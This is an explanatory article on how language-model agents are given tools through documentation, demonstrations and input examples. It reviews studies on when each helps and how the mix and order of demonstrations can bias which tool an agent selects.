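# Tool-use prompting for language-model agents: documentation, demonstrations and biased tool selection

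## What a language model is shown when it is given tools

Tool-use prompting gives a language model tools by putting text about them in its prompt, the input from which the model generates its output. On its own, a language model produces only text. It can write an email but cannot send it, and it cannot look up this morning's exchange rates or a shop's order records. A tool is a function, an API (an interface through which one program makes requests of another), a command or any other program that runs when the model outputs a call to it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools, read the results and call again.

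The text a model is given about a tool can be documentation or a demonstration. Documentation describes what the tool does and how to call it. A demonstration is an example request with the tool call or calls that fulfil it. The choice between them matters because the model has very little other information about the tool.

### The tool-call loop

Suppose a user types "Tell Dana the meeting is at three" into an office assistant, which is an ordinary application that uses a language model. The application sends the model a request containing the user's words and the candidate list, which is the set of tools available to the model at that moment, each with its documentation. The model answers with a tool call, a structured message that names one tool and gives the arguments to run it with. The application runs the tool and sends the model a second request containing the first request, the tool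 call and the tool's result. The model then either writes an answer for the user or makes another call, which the application handles in the same way.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* reduces it to a loop that continues as long as the model's responses end in tool calls. A response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write their code on that assumption.

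The model receives a tool's documentation and, later, the result of calling it, but not its code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that the model "never receives your implementation". For a few tools, such as web search, the code runs on Anthropic's servers rather than in the developer's application, but the model still only issues a request and reads the result.

Tool documentation reaches the model as text in its prompt. When a developer submits a list of tools, Anthropic turns it into a system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's message. The prompt begins with a sentence saying that the model has access to a set of tools, followed by formatting instructions, the definition of every tool, and any instructions the developer wrote. OpenAI does much the same, so tool definitions use up part of the limited text a model can take in, and the developer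 pays for them as input.

Until a tool returns its first result, the model has only a text description of it. Two tools with identical documentation but different code therefore look the same. If a tool is documented as saving a draft but its code sends the message, the model can detect the mistake only from the result, and only if the result shows that the message was sent.

### One tool, documented and demonstrated

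Here is an invented tool for sending email, with documentation in the usual format.

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an email from the user's account at once. There is no way to recall it. Do not use for drafts.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Email address of the recipient"},
      "subject": {"type": "string"},
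      "body": {"type": "string", "description": "Plain text, no HTML"},
      "cc": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"},
             "description": "Addresses to copy in"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

All of this is documentation. The description, in the narrow sense, is only the prose field that states the tool's purpose and limits. The part under "parameters" is the parameter schema, a machine-readable list of the tool's inputs with their names, types and structure. (Anthropic's name for that field is "input_schema", but the content is the same.)

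And here is the same tool in two demonstrations, the second of which also uses a tool for looking up contacts.

| Request | Tool calls that serve it |
|---|---|
| Tell dana@example.com that Tuesday's meeting has moved to 3 pm. | `send_email(to="dana@example.com", subject="Tuesday's meeting", body="Hello Dana, Tuesday's meeting has moved to 3 pm.")` |
| Ask Priya for the March invoice. | `find_contact(name="Priya")`, which returns `priya@example.com`; then `send_email(to="priya@example.com", subject="March invoice", body="Hello Priya, could you send me the March invoice?")` |

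Only the documentation states that the tool can copy other people in, that it takes plain text, and that a sent message is final. The two demonstrations don't include `cc`, so a model given only those would have to guess the field's name if a user wanted to copy someone in. The demonstrations also don't show which of their features are rules. Both emails begin with "Hello" and go to one person, which could be a requirement of the tool, a preference of the user or an accident.

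The demonstrations show how to get from a person's request to a set of calls. The second one shows that the model should look up a bare first name before sending the email, and that "ask Priya" is enough authority to send a message without showing the user a draft. The documentation of `send_email` settles neither point, because it describes one tool and no particular task. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, make the same distinction between demonstrations, which show tools interacting on a specific task, and documentation, which describes what individual tools do. They prefer documentation, which in their tests often worked as well alone as with demonstrations. They also point out that documentation usually exists already, because people write it when they build a tool, whereas somebody has to write demonstrations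 for each new kind of task.

Anthropic lets developers attach input examples to a tool. These are halfway between documentation and demonstrations, because they give sample sets of arguments without a user request. Its weather tool has three examples: one has San Francisco in Fahrenheit, one has Tokyo in Celsius, and one has New York with no unit, which shows that the unit is optional. Each example must fit the schema, or the API rejects the whole request. Input examples can clarify the format of a call, but they don't help the model decide when to make one.

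### Whether to call, which tool, and with what arguments

Each time round the loop, a model must decide whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and what arguments to pass. Suppose its tools include `send_email` and a calendar tool, `answer_invitation`. The model can answer "How do I politely turn down a dinner invitation?" without a tool, but it needs one for "Turn down Sam's dinner invitation." It should use `answer_invitation` if Sam sent a calendar entry and `send_email` if Sam just wrote a note. To send an email, it must also supply a suitable message and Sam's address, and it could give a different Sam's address even after choosing the right tool.

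Developers can make some of these decisions themselves. By default, OpenAI's API leaves all three to the model. A setting called "required" forces at least one call, so the model no longer decides whether to call. Naming a particular function also removes the choice of tool and leaves only the arguments. A further option, strict mode, makes the arguments conform to the schema, but a correctly formatted address can still be the wrong one. Anthropic offers similar settings, but its API rejects forced calls for the model Claude Mythos Preview and for any request that uses extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tells developers to influence the choice of tool through the prompt.

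Researchers can also measure the decisions separately. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to use five tools and then had it complete short statements with a missing fact, such as a date or a place. The model called a question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases, a different tool in 0.7% and no tool in 1.2%. These figures are weak evidence of good judgement on the first two decisions, because the set-up made both easy. The researchers had disabled Wikipedia search, the obvious alternative. They also let the model start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), whereas normally it would have to be the most likely.

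These decisions are not fully independent. A parameter schema is meant to govern arguments, but it also affects which tool a model picks. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, showed this for tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. Sometimes the effect is sensible. When a request called for copying a second person on an email and only one of the email tools had a field for this, all five models in the study chose that tool. Models also have preferences unrelated to a tool's relevance or usefulness, and when such a preference is systematic, it is called tool-selection bias.

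### From worked examples to trained tool use

In 2022 and 2023 researchers mostly taught models to use tools by example, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The researchers wrote one to six sample solutions by hand, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, where a thought is text in which the model reasons without affecting the outside world. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and actions and 25.7% with actions alone. Reasoning without tools scored 29.4%, so access to a tool did not guarantee better answers, though the Wikipedia tool was deliberately crude. Schick and colleagues used examples to produce training data.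 For each tool they wrote a prompt with a few demonstrations, had the model insert candidate calls into ordinary text, and ran the calls. They kept a call only if the call and its result together made the text that followed easier to predict, by a set margin, than no call or a call without its result. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls. Two other systems, Chameleon and VisProg, used demonstrations in the prompt. VisProg had 20 modules for working with images but no documentation for any of them, so Hsieh and colleagues had to write some before they could test it.

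Model developers have since made tool calling part of training. OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the prompt in a syntax its models were trained on. For a few common tools, such as the one for running shell commands, Anthropic has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact definitions, and it says that Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. But every new data source still needed its own custom link to every application. To solve this, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed MCP, an open standard that lets independently run servers offer tools and their documentation to any agent whose application supports it. By December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), there were more than 10,000 active public servers, ChatGPT, Gemini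 and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol, and Anthropic was handing it over to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. The announcement of the July 2026 release, by Model Context Protocol (2026), puts downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The standard is clearly no longer niche, although downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

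The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps the same loop but changes who writes the text. Under its draft specification, the application asks a server for its tools and receives a name, a description and an input schema for each. The application can then show these to the model, and it sends any resulting call back to the server. A developer who connects an agent to ten servers therefore lets ten outside authors write part of the prompt. These authors do not coordinate, and tool names need only be unique within one server, so an agent's list may well include several tools called "search". In metadata for 367,174 MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 169 records named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them.

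### What "zero-shot" means now

Zero-shot prompting supplies no demonstrations, and few-shot prompting supplies a few. Both terms describe the prompt, not how the model learned the task, so a zero-shot result can come from a model already trained to use tools. The term was already used loosely in 2023, when Schick and colleagues reported zero-shot results for a model they had just fine-tuned on text full of tool calls. They meant that the test prompts contained no demonstrations.

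The gap between what the prompt shows and what the model saw in training is far wider with current models. A model may have no demonstrations in its prompt but many thousands of tool calls in its training, some of them with the very tool being tested. When it uses a tool well zero-shot, the cause may be the documentation or the training, and the score alone can't show which. A model's performance with a shell command its developer trained it to use is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a company's in-house booking system. Nor can results from models of 2022 and 2023 simply be carried over to models with this kind of training, even where the prompts are identical.

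A developer who gives an agent tools still has to decide what to put in the prompt. This means knowing when documentation is enough, and which demonstrations help without tying the agent to the tools shown in them. The developer also has to decide how to write descriptions and schemas, and how many candidate tools to list. If several tools can do the same job, the developer needs to know whether the agent favours one for a bad reason, and what can be done about it. Because the application acts on the model's calls, the developer also needs to know how to keep those actions reliable and let a person stop them.

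## When documentation is enough and when examples help

Demonstrations take extra work to write, so developers would like to know when documentation alone is enough. Two studies tested this by giving a model documentation, demonstrations, both or neither, and got opposite results. Hsieh and colleagues (2023) found that documentation helped far more than demonstrations on a large set of unfamiliar commands. In *Meta-Tool*, Kumar (2026) found that five demonstrations helped a small model much more than documentation did. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the models in the two studies lacked different information.

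### The 2023 case for documentation

Hsieh and colleagues gave a model a request and a set of tools. The model planned all its tool calls in a short program before seeing any results, and a separate environment ran the program. This setup is simpler than the loop a current agent runs in. The researchers independently varied whether the prompt contained documentation and how many demonstrations it contained, from none to 16. In most tests the model was gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT available at the time.

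Three of the six tasks were existing benchmarks. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, some with pictures, and TabMWP has maths problems about tables. NLVRv2 asks whether a statement is true of a pair of images, and the tools for it were the 20 image modules of VisProg. These were the scores without any demonstrations:

| Benchmark | Number of tools | Without documentation | With documentation |
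|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 7 | 78.25 | 79.91 |
| TabMWP | 9 | 84.13 | 92.69 |
| NLVRv2 | 20 | 0 | 63.40 |

ScienceQA could hardly have shown a difference, because tools of any kind helped little there. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in text without tools, scored 78.54 on the same questions. The zero on NLVRv2 is also less informative than it looks. Without documentation or demonstrations, the model presumably couldn't have known the names of VisProg's modules, so it couldn't write a program that would run. Almost any text about the modules would have raised the score.

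On TabMWP, documentation alone came close to the 93.88 that an earlier system, Chameleon, scored with 16 demonstrations. On NLVRv2, documentation alone scored 63.4, slightly below what four demonstrations achieved. VisProg without documentation scored 43.1 on average with two demonstrations (the result depended heavily on which two), 66.5 with four and 69.1 with twelve. The NLVRv2 results don't fit well with the researchers' general preference for documentation, though documentation alone came within six points of the best score.

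The NLVRv2 documentation also included examples. Each module's entry contained an explanation, the module's inputs and outputs, and sample calls, such as a question about the colour of a car in an image. The entry for the module that evaluates expressions also included a correct call next to an incorrect one. These samples are input examples rather than demonstrations, so the test still counts as zero-shot, but it doesn't show that prose and a list of parameters would have been enough.

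Documentation can tell a model when to avoid a tool and why. On ScienceQA, the researchers noticed that the image-captioning tool often produced poor captions, so they added a warning to its documentation that the captions might be inaccurate and that the model should avoid the tool unless necessary. Demonstrations could only have left the tool out, leaving the model to guess why.

### Two hundred renamed commands

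The strongest evidence for documentation comes from a benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues built. They wanted a large set of tools that the model could not have memorised, so they took 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line interface and renamed them. The command `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. They posed 50 questions about setting up cloud services, each requiring at least two commands.

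They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's commands that were right with the share of required commands it produced. They also tested an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002.

| Text in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best average of 5, 10 or 15) | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.37 | 0.45 |
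| Documentation and demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

Some answers included ordinary Linux commands such as `touch`, which gpt-3.5-turbo already handled well. The researchers think this explains its better score with neither documentation nor demonstrations. It needed help with the renamed commands, but demonstrations helped only a little.

One of their cases shows why. A question called for copying data with an uncommon option, `--port`. Working from demonstrations, several of which involved copying data, the model wrote `-P` instead. That option doesn't exist in the renamed toolkit, but it sets the port in `scp`, a familiar Linux command for copying files. With the documentation in its prompt, the model wrote `--port` correctly. It also included a step the question had left unstated, creating a topic before sending messages to it.

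A model that lacks a fact about a tool may fill the gap from a similar tool in its training data, and the result can look correct on a casual reading, as the `-P` error does. The more a company's in-house tool resembles a well-known public one, the more its documentation needs to state the differences.

The researchers also varied how much documentation the model received by cutting it off at different word counts. Scores rose up to 600 words and then fell. They attribute the fall to the difficulty models of the time had with long texts. The later words may also have been less useful, because the documentation came from web pages and the researchers deliberately left in unrelated material, such as terms and links, to see how the model coped with realistic text. The 600-word figure comes from two old models and one set of manuals, so it would be a mistake to adopt it as a target length.

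### How far the 2023 result carries

The gap between 0.19 and 0.45 is large, but the comparison favoured documentation in two ways.

First, the demonstrations covered few of the commands. If each used two or three, fifteen demonstrations could show at most 45 of the 200. For most questions, the model probably had to use a command whose new name it had never seen. Second, the documentation was specific to the question. The manuals for all 200 commands would not fit in one prompt, so the researchers ran a simple keyword search with each question and kept the ten best matches, cut to 600 words. This gave the model facts about likely commands and narrowed its choice from 200 tools to about ten. The researchers describe no such search for the demonstrations. A fairer test would have picked demonstrations to match each question too.

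So the experiment supports only the claim that documentation can cover many more tools than a handful of demonstrations can. This should hold for newer models as well, because it depends mostly on the number of tools and demonstrations. The experiment doesn't establish that a model learns more about a given tool from its manual than from seeing it in use.

Adding demonstrations to documentation made no clear difference in these results. Average scores with both were slightly lower than with documentation alone, and Hsieh and colleagues suggest that extra demonstrations can be redundant or even harmful. But the differences were only 0.01 to 0.03 on 50 questions, and scores varied by about as much from one set of demonstrations to another. The results table also appears to give the scores of the best single sets, and the highest of these, 0.49, is above the score for documentation alone.

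The researchers make a bolder claim about image editing and video tracking, where they show individual cases but give no scores. They added three new vision models to VisProg, with documentation only, and found that gpt-3.5-turbo combined them in the same way as two recent systems built by people, Grounded-SAM and Track Anything. They say the model reinvented those systems, which is too generous for Grounded-SAM. That system uses one model to find an object in an image and another to trace its outline. The documentation for the second tool included a sample in which the first tool finds a fish and the second outlines it, so the key combination was already in the prompt. The result is still useful because the model applied the pattern to a new request, but it relied partly on a few lines of example code.

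Both language models were superseded long ago, so the F1 scores are out of date. Current models accept much longer prompts, and one of them might do better with neither kind of text, with both, or with documentation far longer than 600 words.

### A small model that needed demonstrations

Kumar's study originally tested whether a second neural network could use a tool's documentation and a few demonstrations to adjust a small language model's weights to suit the tool. Average success was 47.0% with or without the adjustment. To find out what affected success, he removed the demonstrations, the documentation, or both.

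Kumar tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has about 3.2 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card, on 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks cover writing a line of code that loads a suitable machine-learning model (Gorilla APIBench), writing SQL database queries (Spider 2.0), navigating websites (WebArena) and writing commands for bash, a Linux command line (InterCode). Each demonstration paired a request with the correct output. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

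| Text in the prompt | Gorilla | Spider 2.0 | WebArena | InterCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Documentation only | 2 | 24 | 26 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Five demonstrations only | 34 | 62 | 28 | 44 | 42.0 |
| Both | 38 | 64 | 32 | 54 | 47.0 |

Documentation adds 22 points on its own, but only 5 when the model already has five demonstrations. Demonstrations add 38.5 points on their own and 21.5 on top of documentation. Using both adds 43.5 points, which is 17 less than the sum of their separate gains. This suggests that documentation and demonstrations supply some of the same information and so partly substitute for each other.

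In an appendix, Kumar reaches the opposite conclusion and calls the interaction "synergistic" because demonstrations contribute 21.5 points and documentation 5, a total of 26.5, well short of 43.5. But each of those figures measures what one kind of text adds when the other is already in the prompt. Neither figure counts what either kind of text could have supplied alone, so their sum is bound to be too low when the two kinds of text overlap.

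Documentation and examples overlap most on WebArena and InterCode, where either one alone gives the model most of the score it reaches with both. They overlap almost not at all on Gorilla, because the model solves only one task in 50 with documentation alone.

### Sample size and output format

Each benchmark has 50 tasks, so one task is worth 2 points. Once the model has demonstrations, adding documentation helps it solve one more task on Spider 2.0. The average benefit of 5 points is ten tasks out of 200, which is about one standard error if the two conditions are treated as separate samples. Using the same tasks in both should make the comparison somewhat more precise. Kumar also reports two averages for documentation without demonstrations, 25.5% in one table and 27.0% in another, a difference of three tasks. The small gains in this study are therefore uncertain, but the gains of 20 points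 or more are too large to dismiss as noise.

Agents solved 43 more tasks with documentation and demonstrations than with documentation alone, and 38 of these tasks came from Gorilla and Spider 2.0.

On Gorilla, demonstrations seem to help mostly by showing the model the output format. Marking is strict. For the request to load MobileNet, the expected answer is `torchvision.models.mobilenet_v2(pretrained=True)`, and an answer with a different model name or parameter format can fail. A single demonstration raised the score from 2% to 24%. When Kumar put structural errors into two of the five demonstrations, the score fell from 38% to 14%, whereas on InterCode it fell by only 2 points. All 31 failures that remained with five correct demonstrations were format errors. GPT-5, a far larger model, also scored 38% with the same prompt, although it beat the small model by 22 points on WebArena and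 18 on InterCode. If Gorilla mainly tested whether a model understood the tools, GPT-5 should have done better there too.

On Spider 2.0, the demonstrations may have revealed part of the answer. Kumar's sample prompt has three small tables, for employees, departments and projects. Its demonstrations combine the employees and departments tables, and the test question, about departments with a high total salary, needs the same two. With five demonstrations, all 18 failures were reasoning errors in correctly formed queries. But Kumar reports error types only for prompts with five demonstrations, so we can't tell how many of the failures without demonstrations were due to format.

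The sample prompt for InterCode raises the same doubt about documentation. Apart from its demonstrations, it has a title, a sentence asking for bash commands, and an instruction to output only the command, but no manual for any command. If the prompts in the documentation-only condition looked like this, then the jump from 10% to 50% came largely from telling the model how to format its answer. Kumar's account of the method doesn't settle this, because he says a separate model encodes the documentation, but the sample prompts contain plain text.

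Kumar concludes that developers should put effort into good examples rather than elaborate ways of adapting a model. His results support this for a small model and a fixed type of task. They provide little evidence about large models, because he tested GPT-5 only with documentation and demonstrations together, or about agents that take many steps, because each test involved a single response.

### Why the two studies disagree

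A demonstration is useful to the extent that the next request resembles it. In Kumar's tests, every task in a benchmark required the same kind of output, which five demonstrations could show. In the cloud-command test, nearly every question required different commands, and a demonstration of one command did not show the options of another. The NLVRv2 results from Hsieh and colleagues fit this explanation. The images and statements changed, but every program used the same 20 modules in the same style, and four demonstrations were enough to outperform documentation.

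Model size probably matters too. Kumar's 3-billion-parameter model solved almost nothing without help, and its developer can't count on it to infer an output format from a brief instruction. A model with extensive training in tool calls has already learned how to format them, so when it fails, it is more likely to be missing information specific to the tool.

A developer can apply this by looking at a sample of real requests. If an agent only turns questions into queries on one database, the correct outputs will look alike, and a few demonstrations are likely to help. If it administers a cloud platform with hundreds of commands, documentation has to come first, with a search step if the documentation is too long for one prompt. Demonstrations can still show how to combine the most used commands, but they may bias the agent towards the tools they include.

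### What a parameter schema leaves open

Complete and correct documentation can still fail to show a model how to fill in a tool's fields. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) illustrates this with a tool for creating support tickets that requires only a title. The optional fields include a priority, a due date, labels, details of the person reporting the problem, and an escalation section with a level, a response time in hours and an option to notify a manager.

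The schema defines the due date as text, so "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are equally valid, although the ticket system may accept only one of them. It also defines the reporter's ID as text but doesn't specify whether IDs look like "12345" or "USR-12345". It allows contact details but doesn't specify which tickets need them. It also doesn't connect the escalation level to the priority, so a model could mark a ticket as critical and leave the escalation section empty.

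Anthropic's solution is to attach three input examples. The first is a critical fault on a login page, with every section filled in and a response time of four hours. The second is a request for a dark mode, with labels and the reporter's name and ID, but no contact details, due date or escalation. The third is a documentation update with only a title. Anthropic says Claude can learn from these examples how to format dates and IDs, how to build the nested reporter section, and which optional fields go with which kind of ticket.

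The date and ID formats don't really need examples, because a developer could write "use YYYY-MM-DD" in the field's description and explain the "USR-" prefix the same way. The relation between fields is a better case for examples, because it would take several sentences to describe and three examples show it at once. But examples, like demonstrations, don't show which of their features are rules. If every critical ticket must have a four-hour response time, the developer should state that in the description and use the examples to illustrate it.

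Anthropic reports that input examples raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on complex parameters in its internal tests. If it holds up, this is a large gain that removes almost two-thirds of the errors. But Anthropic doesn't give the model, the number of tests or the tools involved, or say whether the tools' descriptions already spelled out the conventions. In the ticket tool as published, none of the fields has a description. If the test tools also lacked field descriptions, the figure compares having examples with having no information about the conventions, and a few clear sentences of description might have achieved much of the same gain.

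Anthropic recommends input examples for tools with nested inputs, many optional fields or system-specific conventions. It also recommends them to help a model tell similar tools apart, such as `create_ticket` and `create_incident`. It sees less benefit for tools with one obvious parameter or for standard formats such as URLs. It suggests one to five examples per tool, with realistic values and a mix of full, partial and minimal calls.

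### What developers now advise about examples

In mid-2025, Anthropic told developers to prioritize tool descriptions over examples and to add examples only once the description was complete. Input examples now have their own field, which makes them easier to supply, and the schema check catches some mistakes in them. Anthropic's current guide still calls clear descriptions the most important thing, and suggests input examples for tools whose inputs are complex, nested or sensitive to format.

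OpenAI recommends examples and edge cases in its current guide to function calling, especially to fix recurring failures. But it also warns that adding examples "may hurt performance for reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The guide gives no data or explanation for this, so the warning is hard to weigh. It still matters, because many of the models that developers now use for agents are reasoning models.

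Two other OpenAI guides, both written for the earlier o-series of reasoning models, suggest when the risk arises. *Reasoning best practices* advises trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It also advises matching any examples closely to the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results. Such discrepancies plausibly explain at least some of the harm. If the instructions require a confirmation before every refund and an example skips it, the model has two conflicting rules and can't determine which one the developer meant by reasoning carefully about the prompt.

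OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* reports that reasoning models benefit less from few-shot prompting than other models do, but that examples can still improve tool calls when a model struggles to construct the arguments. The guide illustrates this with a tool that searches files using the program ripgrep. Characters such as brackets and full stops have special meanings in ripgrep's search patterns, so a model has to put a backslash before each one to match it literally. The tool's description states this rule and then gives five pieces of text with the correct pattern for each.

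OpenAI reports that this description scored 6% higher in a test of tool-calling accuracy than a wordier alternative. The test doesn't isolate the effect of examples. Besides the examples, the higher-scoring version adds the rule about backslashes near the start and leaves out much of the background. To find out which change mattered, a developer would have to test them separately.

Samples can also go inside the documentation of a single field, where they add very little text. The meeting tool in Google's function-calling guide describes its date field as "Date of the meeting (e.g., '2024-07-29')", and its time field also includes a sample. When one value is enough to show the format, a sample like this can replace a separate input example, but it can't show how several fields depend on each other.

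OpenAI and Anthropic both suggest examples for difficulties that remain after the developer has described the tool, not as a replacement for documentation. None of these pages includes an experiment that would show whether a particular agent needs examples, so it makes sense to start with documentation, run the agent on realistic requests, and look at what goes wrong before adding anything.

### Matching the text to what the model lacks

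The type of failure usually indicates what to add. More examples of well-formed arguments are unlikely to help an agent that often chooses the wrong tool, and a longer description of the tool's purpose won't help one that keeps writing dates in the wrong format.

The order of steps is a less obvious case because either the tools or company policy can impose it. In the cloud-command test, the tools required a topic to exist before anyone could send messages to it, and the model inferred this order from the documentation. But a refund tool may work on an ineligible order, so its documentation may never mention the eligibility check that company policy requires. OpenAI recommends that developers write such a sequence into the instructions as numbered steps, naming the tool for each: confirm delivery, check the refund policy, create the refund, notify the customer. A demonstration can show the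 same sequence, but the model then has to work out which steps are compulsory.

Strict mode can enforce the output format of an ordinary tool call, so examples are unnecessary for that purpose. They are more useful when the output is free text that has to follow a pattern, such as a database query or a line of code, and most useful when the model is small.

| What the model is missing | How the failure looks | Text that supplies it |
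|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It picks the wrong tool, or calls a tool when it should just answer | A description of what the tool does and when to use it |
| Syntax | It invents an option or field, such as `-P` for `--port` | The parameter schema, or the manual for that command |
| Convention | The call is valid, but a date has the wrong format or a critical ticket has no escalation | A sentence in the field's description for a simple rule; input examples as well when several fields depend on each other |
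| Output format | The content is right, but the application can't use it | Strict mode for structured calls; an instruction and a few demonstrations for free text |
| Order of steps | It issues a refund before checking whether the order is eligible | Documentation if the tools require the order; numbered instructions if it is a policy, with a demonstration if the model still gets it wrong |

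## Choosing demonstrations without biasing the agent

Each demonstration teaches a model how to serve one request, but the model also responds to how often each tool appears in the set, which demonstration comes last, and any wording the requests happen to share. Researchers have mostly measured these effects on simple labelling tasks, in which a model reads a few labelled examples and then labels a new item, so applying their results to tools takes some care.

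### Five demonstrations from an online shop

Suppose an online shop's agent has two tools. `search_help` searches the shop's public help pages, and `query_orders` looks up the customer's own orders in a database. The prompt contains documentation for both tools and these five demonstrations:

| | Request | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is order 5521? | `query_orders(order_id="5521")` |
| 2 | Can I return sale items? | `search_help(query="return sale items")` |
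| 3 | Do you ship to Norway? | `search_help(query="shipping Norway")` |
| 4 | How do I clean suede boots? | `search_help(query="clean suede boots")` |
| 5 | How much is express shipping? | `search_help(query="express shipping price")` |

A customer then asks, "How much was shipping on my last order?" The agent should call `query_orders`, which has the exact amount. If it calls `search_help`, it will find the price list and may quote the standard rate to a customer who paid for express. The answer would look normal, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

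Every demonstration is correct, but the set favours `search_help`. The last four of the five demonstrations use it. The only request that leads to the database contains an order number, so the model could use the database only for requests with order numbers, and the new request doesn't have one. The demonstration about express shipping, which is worded most like the new request, also uses `search_help`.

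If four in five customers really do ask about things on the help pages, the model can learn from a four-to-one mix which tool is more likely to be right when a request is ambiguous. But "my last order" isn't ambiguous, so a preference for `search_help` here would be tool-selection bias.

### Frequent answers, late answers and order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label new ones. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the examples (majority label bias) and labels near the end (recency bias). When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, it called nearly 90% of the new reviews negative, although half of them were positive. Recency bias outweighed majority label bias here. In the shop's prompt, both biases push the model towards `search_help`.

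Choosing from a long list of tools resembles completing statements of fact, another task in the study, because the right answer often appears in none of the examples. Given four examples, the model repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, though one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last example's answer about twice as much as the first's.

Changing only the order of the demonstrations can greatly change a model's accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the same four film reviews, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the order. Most of the bad orders led the model to give one label far too often. A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order scored 88.7%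 with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. Larger models were often steadier, but not on every task. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews and 7.3 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

Accidental regularities are harder to measure, but *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why they affect an agent's behavior. Replacing the labels in the examples with random ones barely reduced the accuracy of 12 models. The models mainly used the examples to learn which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format the answer. So if every database demonstration happens to include an order number, the agent may treat the order number as part of the task.

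### Results on newer models

Order still matters on newer models, though apparently less than the 2021 figures suggest. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, on classification, maths and general knowledge. Each task had ten sets of demonstrations, and each set was tried in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across sets in the same order. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations (2.3 points against 2.0).

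The 54-to-93 range from 2021 is the gap between the best and worst orders for one small model, so it isn't comparable with a standard deviation. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points puts the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart. That gap is large enough to matter to a developer, though much smaller than the difference between guessing and near-perfect accuracy.

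*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides some evidence against recency bias. Reordering twelve demonstrations did not change the model's average margin between labels, because internal components that the paper calls brakes offset a pull towards the last label. When the researchers disabled 24 brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last. But individual orders can still bias the model even when the average over many orders does not change, and a developer usually ships only one order. *SMMILE* (2025) did find recency bias in models that answer medical questions about images.

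An agent may be more likely to overlook a tool that is missing from the demonstrations than one that is merely rare in them. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight descriptions of animals, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. Qwen3-8B did this easily without any examples. With examples, it was right 86% of the time when they were balanced, 42% when seven of the eight were cats, and never when all eight were. Liu also tested replacing the labels with five nonsense words. Four models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", as if the examples had listed every permitted answer.

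These were mostly base models, which have no training in following instructions, and their prompts didn't list the possible labels. An agent has documentation for every candidate tool, which should weaken the effect. Formatting the prompt as a chat also reduced the loss to 18 points in one instruction-trained model. Still, a developer who demonstrates only one of two tools takes an avoidable risk.

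Demonstrations can influence even the strongest models. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three current closed models on a puzzle about hidden connections between words, with their reasoning suppressed. All three improved substantially when given demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. The models clearly still learn patterns from a prompt, though this doesn't show that they copy accidental features.

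### The missing experiment on tools

None of these experiments involves choosing a tool. There seems to be no published test that changes the mix or order of tools in the demonstrations, keeps the request and documentation the same, and measures which tool a current model calls. So the shop example is a plausible prediction from labelling tasks, and nobody knows how large the effect is in current agents.

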